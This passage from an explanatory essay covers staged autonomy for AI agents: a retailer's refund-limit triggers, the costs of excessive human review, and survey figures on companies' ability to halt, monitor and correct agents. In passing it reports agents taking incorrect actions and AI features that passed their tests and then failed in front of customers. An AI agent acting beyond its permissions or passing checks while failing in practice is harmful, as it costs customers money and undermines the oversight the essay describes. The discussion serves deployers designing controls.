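- If a stop drill takes longer than the hold on payments, the limit returns to $50 until a repeat drill succeeds.
- If the clerks' catch rate falls below 60%, they settle all refunds over $50 by hand until it recovers.

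When the last trigger is met, clerks settle the complaints by hand. The usual response to a problem is to make people approve everything, but clerks who are missing errors would miss them in the approval queue too. Working by hand makes them look at the evidence for themselves and gives them practice. It also takes longer, so the retailer may have to let some customers wait.

A permission should be quick to withdraw and slow to restore. The expiry date in stage 4 also helps, because an agent that everyone forgets about ends up with less autonomy instead of keeping a permission that nobody has examined for years.

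### The cost of too much caution

Keeping people in charge of every decision also has costs. Suppose the 100 larger refunds average $250, 2% are wrong, and the retailer later recovers half the money from wrong refunds that review misses. Clerks catch 75% of the wrong refunds, but their time costs $150 a day. Software catches 50% and costs almost nothing. With clerks, the retailer loses about $63 in bad refunds and pays $150 for review, or $213 in total. With software, it loses $125. The clerks prevent more bad refunds, but using them costs the retailer $88 a day more, not counting the customers' wait.

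The result depends heavily on the error rate. If the higher limit attracted more fraud and 6% of the refunds were wrong, the clerks would cost about $338 a day in total and the software $375, so the retailer would do better to keep the clerks. This is another reason to raise the limit in stages and measure the error rate at each stage.

A company can also require evidence that it cannot get. A risk committee used to ordinary software may ask for a complete list of what the agent will do before approving it. Nobody can write that list, because an agent bases its plan on whatever a customer says. If the committee insists, it will reject every agent, including one that could only tell people where their parcels are.

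The committee could instead consider the worst that the agent could do with its permissions. The retailer can't predict every reason the agent might pay a refund, but it can cap how much the payment system pays out per hour and test that the cap works. This approach works less well for messages, because the harm they do can't be added up into a total to cap.

But narrow permissions make an agent less useful. Reid and colleagues talked to companies about their agents and found that they usually set strict limits on the customer-facing ones. The researchers thought it unclear whether more flexible agents would be worth using with customers. If a narrow agent does the job, the retailer loses little by keeping its permissions narrow.

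Slow approval can also push people towards agents that nobody oversees, and an agent that the retailer has approved with a low limit is safer than one that its staff have hidden. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. It found that 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and the same share wanted faster authorisation. About 31% reported unapproved tools in use. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the risk, and said that blocking access doesn't work.

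EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) mentions, among its related stories, an IBM survey in which 75% of respondents said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Some of these delays may have been necessary, since a review that stops a bad project also counts as a delay.

### How ready deployers are

EY, an accounting and consulting firm, and the research company Oxford Economics recently surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government about their organisations' controls on AI agents. According to EconoTimes, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning they could monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their agents.

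The gap between 41% and 6% probably exaggerates the danger, because a company could control its few important agents very well and still fail EY's test by neglecting the minor ones. Two other answers are better evidence of whether companies could correct an agent in time. Only 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% used real-time oversight for most or all of their agents. Meanwhile, 21% let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts.

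In the survey, 99% of respondents reported at least one problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention. The survey didn't measure how serious these were, so they could range from a misspelt email to a lost contract.

Organisations with the full set of controls reported better results. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with full controls said they had prevented every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. Organisations with full controls were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval (54% compared with 33%). This fits the idea that readiness makes autonomy possible. But only about 105 organisations, 6% of the sample, had full controls, and well-run companies may have both better controls and better results for other reasons. Organisations that monitor their agents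 poorly may also have missed some of the incorrect actions that took effect.

EY has an interest in the answer too, because it sells risk consulting and assurance. Its announcement, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), highlights the savings in its title, but the survey can't show that the controls caused them.

A smaller EY poll covered 202 senior AI decision-makers at large American public companies. Of those using agents, 85% said some systems worked without real-time human involvement, and 49% had not adapted their governance framework to agents.

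The technology publication VentureBeat found signs of growing caution. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of respondents whose organisations already let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Only 32% already allowed it, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

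So many companies are unlikely to have changed their minds in a month. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy autonomous agents. VentureBeat drew them from its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part, and the July group was a separate sample. The August group also contained more people with the final say over AI purchases. Plumb points out that the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%, so the different mix can't explain the whole drop. But the buyers in the two months were different people too, and VentureBeat benefits from publishing a dramatic change.

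Plumb also reports that, among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said an agent or another language-model feature had passed its tests in the past year and then caused a failure that customers saw. The survey doesn't count how many others passed and worked well, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it. But many companies have learned from experience that passing tests doesn't prove a feature will work after release, which is a good reason to be cautious.
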